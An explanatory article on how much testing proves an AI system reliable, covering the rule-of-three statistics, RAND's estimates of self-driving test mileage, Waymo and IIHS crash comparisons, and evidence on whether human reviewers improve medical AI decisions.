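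The Act has been in force since August 2024, but these duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, including hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

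### How much testing is enough?

Suppose a regulator will accept at most one serious error in 10,000 decisions. If a machine's true error rate is *p*, the chance that it makes *n* independent decisions without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The regulator wants a test so long that a machine exactly at the limit would pass by luck only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ≈ 3/*p*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, the machine must make about 30,000 decisions without a serious error. Statisticians also use the rule in reverse. After *n* trials without a failure, they can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the machine needs about 47,000 trials to meet the same limit.

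A good machine will often fail this test. One that makes a serious error once in 20,000 decisions on average is twice as safe as the regulator requires, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of making 30,000 decisions without a serious error. A developer therefore needs either a machine with an error rate far below the limit or a longer test that allows a few errors.

The cases also have to be representative. If 1 patient in 100 has had a recent head injury, a test on 30,000 patients includes only about 300 with such an injury. Even with no errors among those 300, the upper bound on the error rate for such patients is 1 per cent, a hundred times the limit. If the developer releases a new version of the model, the old results are only indirect evidence about it.

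No individual could pass a test that requires 30,000 decisions, since a doctor who makes 200 a year would need 150 years. A regulator can reasonably require higher reliability from a machine, because one model may make millions of decisions and repeat the same errors across them. The required reliability should also rise with how freely the machine can act alone, as Rabanser and colleagues recommend for AI agents.

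### RAND on test driving and the cost of waiting

Self-driving cars illustrate these problems. In 2016 RAND, an American research organisation, asked whether test drives could show that such cars were as safe as human drivers. Although people have many crashes in total, they have few per mile, so a test must cover a great distance. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its death rate was no worse than 1.09 per 100 million miles. This follows from the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

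The blog Driverless Future argues that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, because one crash can kill several people. It gives 32,166 fatal crashes and 35,091 deaths, so the correction would add about 9 per cent to RAND's distance.

Proving that a car is modestly better than people takes much longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) compares three estimates. RAND estimated that showing a 20 per cent improvement would take 5 billion miles, while Volvo gave the same distance for 50 per cent and Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, gave 30 billion for 99.9 per cent. All three used the normal distribution, which, according to the paper, is inaccurate when crashes are few. The paper proposes a method that works for between zero and ten fatal crashes.

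But delay can also lead to more deaths. In *The Enemy of Good*, RAND's Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared two policies. One allows self-driving cars to be sold once they are 10 per cent safer than the average driver, and the other waits until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. Waiting did not reduce long-term deaths under any of the conditions they explored, and in the worst case it led to more than half a million additional deaths. Kalra concludes, in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, that demanding flawless cars means losing the benefits of good ones.

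About 36,640 people died on American roads last year. By a rough calculation, if self-driving cars did a tenth of the driving and were 10 per cent safer than people, they would prevent about 1 per cent of those deaths, or some 370 a year. At 90 per cent safer, they would prevent about 3,300. Waiting ten years for the safer cars would mean about 370 more deaths a year with no benefit, provided that the early cars would have improved just as quickly in use. If putting them on the road early slowed their progress, waiting could be better.

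Public anger could slow the adoption of AI systems. In 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. California suspended Cruise's permit, and General Motors later gave up on robotaxis. One severe and strange error can affect public opinion more than a good average record does, and perhaps a company's finances too.

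RAND's two arguments also conflict. Kalra and Groves would allow cars that are 10 per cent safer than people, but a developer would need billions of miles to prove such a small difference. It can only drive that far by putting the cars on public roads. The practical answer is to start with a few cars in easy conditions, count their crashes, and expand only while the results stay good.

### Waymo's record

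By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault. The comparison excludes freeways and gives more weight to human crash rates in the districts where Waymo's cars drive most.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
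|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody is seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| An airbag deploys in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Somebody reports an injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, while human drivers would have been in about 404. The improvement was smallest in rear-end crashes, with 88 for Waymo's cars and an expected 169 for human drivers.

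The percentages imply about 3 serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 58. The gap is too wide to be explained by luck, even though 3 is a small number. If the true average for that distance were 8.8, the top of the 95 per cent interval, the reduction would still be about 85 per cent.

Waymo accepts that it has driven too few miles to draw a conclusion about fatal crashes alone. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. That distance is slightly less than the 275 million miles RAND's test requires, so even a record with no deaths would not pass. In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, puts the distance needed at a billion miles.

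Critics also complain about the source of the evidence. Gizmodo's *Maybe We Should Pump the Brakes on the Idea That Robotaxis Are* points out that Waymo supplies much of the data and that its employees co-wrote much of the research. But the papers went through peer review, and the raw data are public. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* quotes an observer who thought outside analysis would be more credible, but said that "no one else has picked up the baton".

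The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, studied about 50 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (July 2026) reports that the cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes.

The comparison required a good deal of judgement. Companies had to report even trivial bumps, while people don't report around half of their crashes to the police. The researchers went through 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and decided which ones a reasonable driver would have reported. They kept 22 per cent, including 64 crashes involving Waymo cars in driverless operation. Somewhat stricter or more lenient decisions would have changed the 68 per cent figure, though probably not enough to erase the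 advantage.

The results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent below the human rate in Phoenix, 35 per cent below it in San Francisco, and 4 per cent above it in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo itself reports an injury-crash rate 90 per cent below the human rate in San Francisco. That figure covers a longer period and a different kind of crash, and adjusts for the parts of the city where Waymo's cars drive. The two San Francisco figures therefore don't contradict each other, but they show how much the percentage depends on what researchers count.

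### Which drivers should Waymo beat?

The average driver's record includes miles people drive while drunk, half asleep or looking at a phone. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) therefore calls the average too low a bar. In other research, Waymo has compared its cars with an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard. It can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

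People driving newer cars are a more practical comparison. In a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo, covering 25 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general, and 90 per cent fewer than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The age of the human-driven cars therefore explains very little of Waymo's advantage.

The comparison with professional drivers is still missing. In July 2026 researchers at Hunter College and Open Plans, a group that campaigns for safer streets, claimed that Waymo's cars caused serious crashes at 1.5 times the rate of New York's for-hire vehicles. The claim relied on three Waymo crashes, too few to show whether Waymo's rate was somewhat above the professionals' or well below it. The researchers have since retracted the analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data, according to an editor's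 note on Nessen's article *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (2026). Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* still recommends that companies compare their cars with professional drivers before getting a licence.

That recommendation is reasonable regardless of what happened to the figures. A robotaxi should be safer than an Uber driver if it replaces an Uber ride, but it only has to be safer than a drunk driver if it replaces a drunk man's drive home. A city that knew what mix of trips the cars would replace could calculate the right benchmark, which would probably fall between the two.

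Waymo's record also covers limited conditions. The cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). None of the five cities in the comparison gets much snow. In San Antonio, which is not one of the five, floodwater swept away a Waymo car. The record is strong evidence that the cars injure fewer people than average drivers do in places like Phoenix, but weak evidence that they would do so in Minneapolis in January.

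Companies have to report crashes but not miles, and IIHS found that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how often its competitors' cars crash. Regulators could require companies to report both before letting them expand their fleets.

### Does a human reviewer make a machine safer?

A Waymo car can request information from a remote worker in an unusual situation, but the worker doesn't approve every turn. In medicine, many people want a doctor to check every decision a machine makes because they assume two decision-makers will catch more errors than one.

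The evidence for that assumption is poor. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Teams tended to gain when the people were better than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better.

A 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues shows how this can happen. Fifty doctors worked through written cases, and half of the doctors could use GPT-4. The median diagnostic score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 92 per cent, but the doctors who could use it gained little from its greater accuracy.

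The Brighter Side's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* describes a later, more encouraging trial, published in *Nature Medicine*, on managing complicated cases. A chatbot did better than doctors who had only internet searches and medical references. Doctors who used the chatbot matched it, so they evidently took its advice this time. But a hospital hoping that doctors would correct the chatbot's mistakes would want them to do better than the chatbot alone.

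In August 2026 the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors drew a radical conclusion from evidence of this kind in the medical journal *JAMA*. The opening of their article, on Khosla Ventures' *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, sets out the argument:

1. AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five tasks: obtaining relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases.
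2. The gap will probably widen, because AI is improving and doctors who rely on it lose their skills.
3. When AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI together.
4. Therefore AI alone will probably provide better care at these tasks than doctors who supervise AI.

Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reports that Emanuel and his co-authors predict autonomous AI will be ready for some medical work by 2030. In the same article, John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, says doctors "have to be in the loop" and doubts that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. Both sides have something to gain. Whyte's association represents doctors, and EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* identifies one of Emanuel's co-authors as a venture capitalist and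 another as the head of a health technology company.

Critics have mostly attacked the claim that AI already performs as well as doctors. Tod Worner, an internist writing for Blaze Media (2026), objects that Emanuel relies largely on small observational studies, simulated cases and meta-analyses. Worner wants double-blind, placebo-controlled trials. It's unclear what a placebo for a diagnosis would be, but he is right that the studies should measure what happens to patients.

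Adam Rodman similarly argues in Narang (2026) that a study testing language models on real emergency cases doesn't show that using them improves care, even if their diagnoses are good, because emergency doctors mainly have to decide who needs treatment first and where to send them. Ranji adds in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that medicine's decades of trying to improve quality are a reason for caution about Emanuel's prediction.

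A system does well on the fourth task on Emanuel's list if it prescribes according to the guideline. But the guideline doesn't settle whether an 84-year-old woman who keeps falling should take a blood thinner, so the task doesn't measure the skill she needs from her doctor.

Evidence that a machine performs better alone is also weaker support than it seems for leaving it unsupervised, because most studies measure performance by counting right answers. The machine that errs in 2 per cent of cases, with 1 error in 10 severe, has an expected loss of 0.58. Suppose a reviewer catches half the severe errors and none of the others, but also turns 1 in 100 correct decisions into wrong ones, each causing 10 units of harm.

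| | Ordinary errors | Severe errors | All errors | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 1.8% | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.58 |
| Machine with reviewer | 2.8% | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.48 |

A doctor who reviews a machine's recommendations can make them less accurate overall but still protect patients by catching severe errors. Researchers who measured only accuracy would conclude that the hospital should dismiss her. This could happen in practice if severe errors are often absurd enough for a tired doctor to spot, such as a tenfold overdose, but not if they look plausible.

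Reviewers can also improve accuracy. The World Economic Forum's article describes a study of more than 32,000 scans in which radiologists overrode an AI tool in about 2 per cent of cases and were right nearly nine times in ten. Of about 640 overrides, some 570 were right and 70 wrong, a net gain of about 500 correct readings. Hundreds of the corrections were blood clots that the tool had missed. Emanuel could accept this result, since a tool that misses hundreds of clots may not be "consistently" better than a radiologist. But it shows that the value of review has to be assessed for each tool and task. The figures leave out errors that the tool and the radiologist both made.

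Those shared mistakes may become more common as machines improve. The same article cites a review in which wrong advice from a machine increased people's incorrect decisions by about a quarter. IIHS describes a similar problem in cars that steer and brake themselves but require a driver to supervise. Supervising is monotonous, so drivers' attention fades, and many trust the system too much. If a machine makes a serious error once in 10,000 decisions and a reviewer checks 50 a day, she would see one about every 200 working days and would have to stay alert all that time to catch it.

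Removing the human reviewer would create other problems. epocrates, a medical reference service, notes that insurers have no way to pay for care without a clinician, and that regulation and liability are both based on a clinician supervising. A hospital might therefore keep a reviewer mainly so that someone can take the blame. That would be unfair if she had ten seconds per case and no realistic chance of finding an error.

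A hospital can test its reviewers the same way it tests its machine. Airport security companies insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to check whether screeners notice them. A hospital could do the same by adding a few deliberately wrong recommendations to a reviewer's queue and intercepting any she approves before they reach a patient. A reviewer who catches 18 out of 20 is an effective safeguard against errors of that kind. If she catches only three, the hospital should give her fewer cases and more time, or stop counting her as a safeguard.
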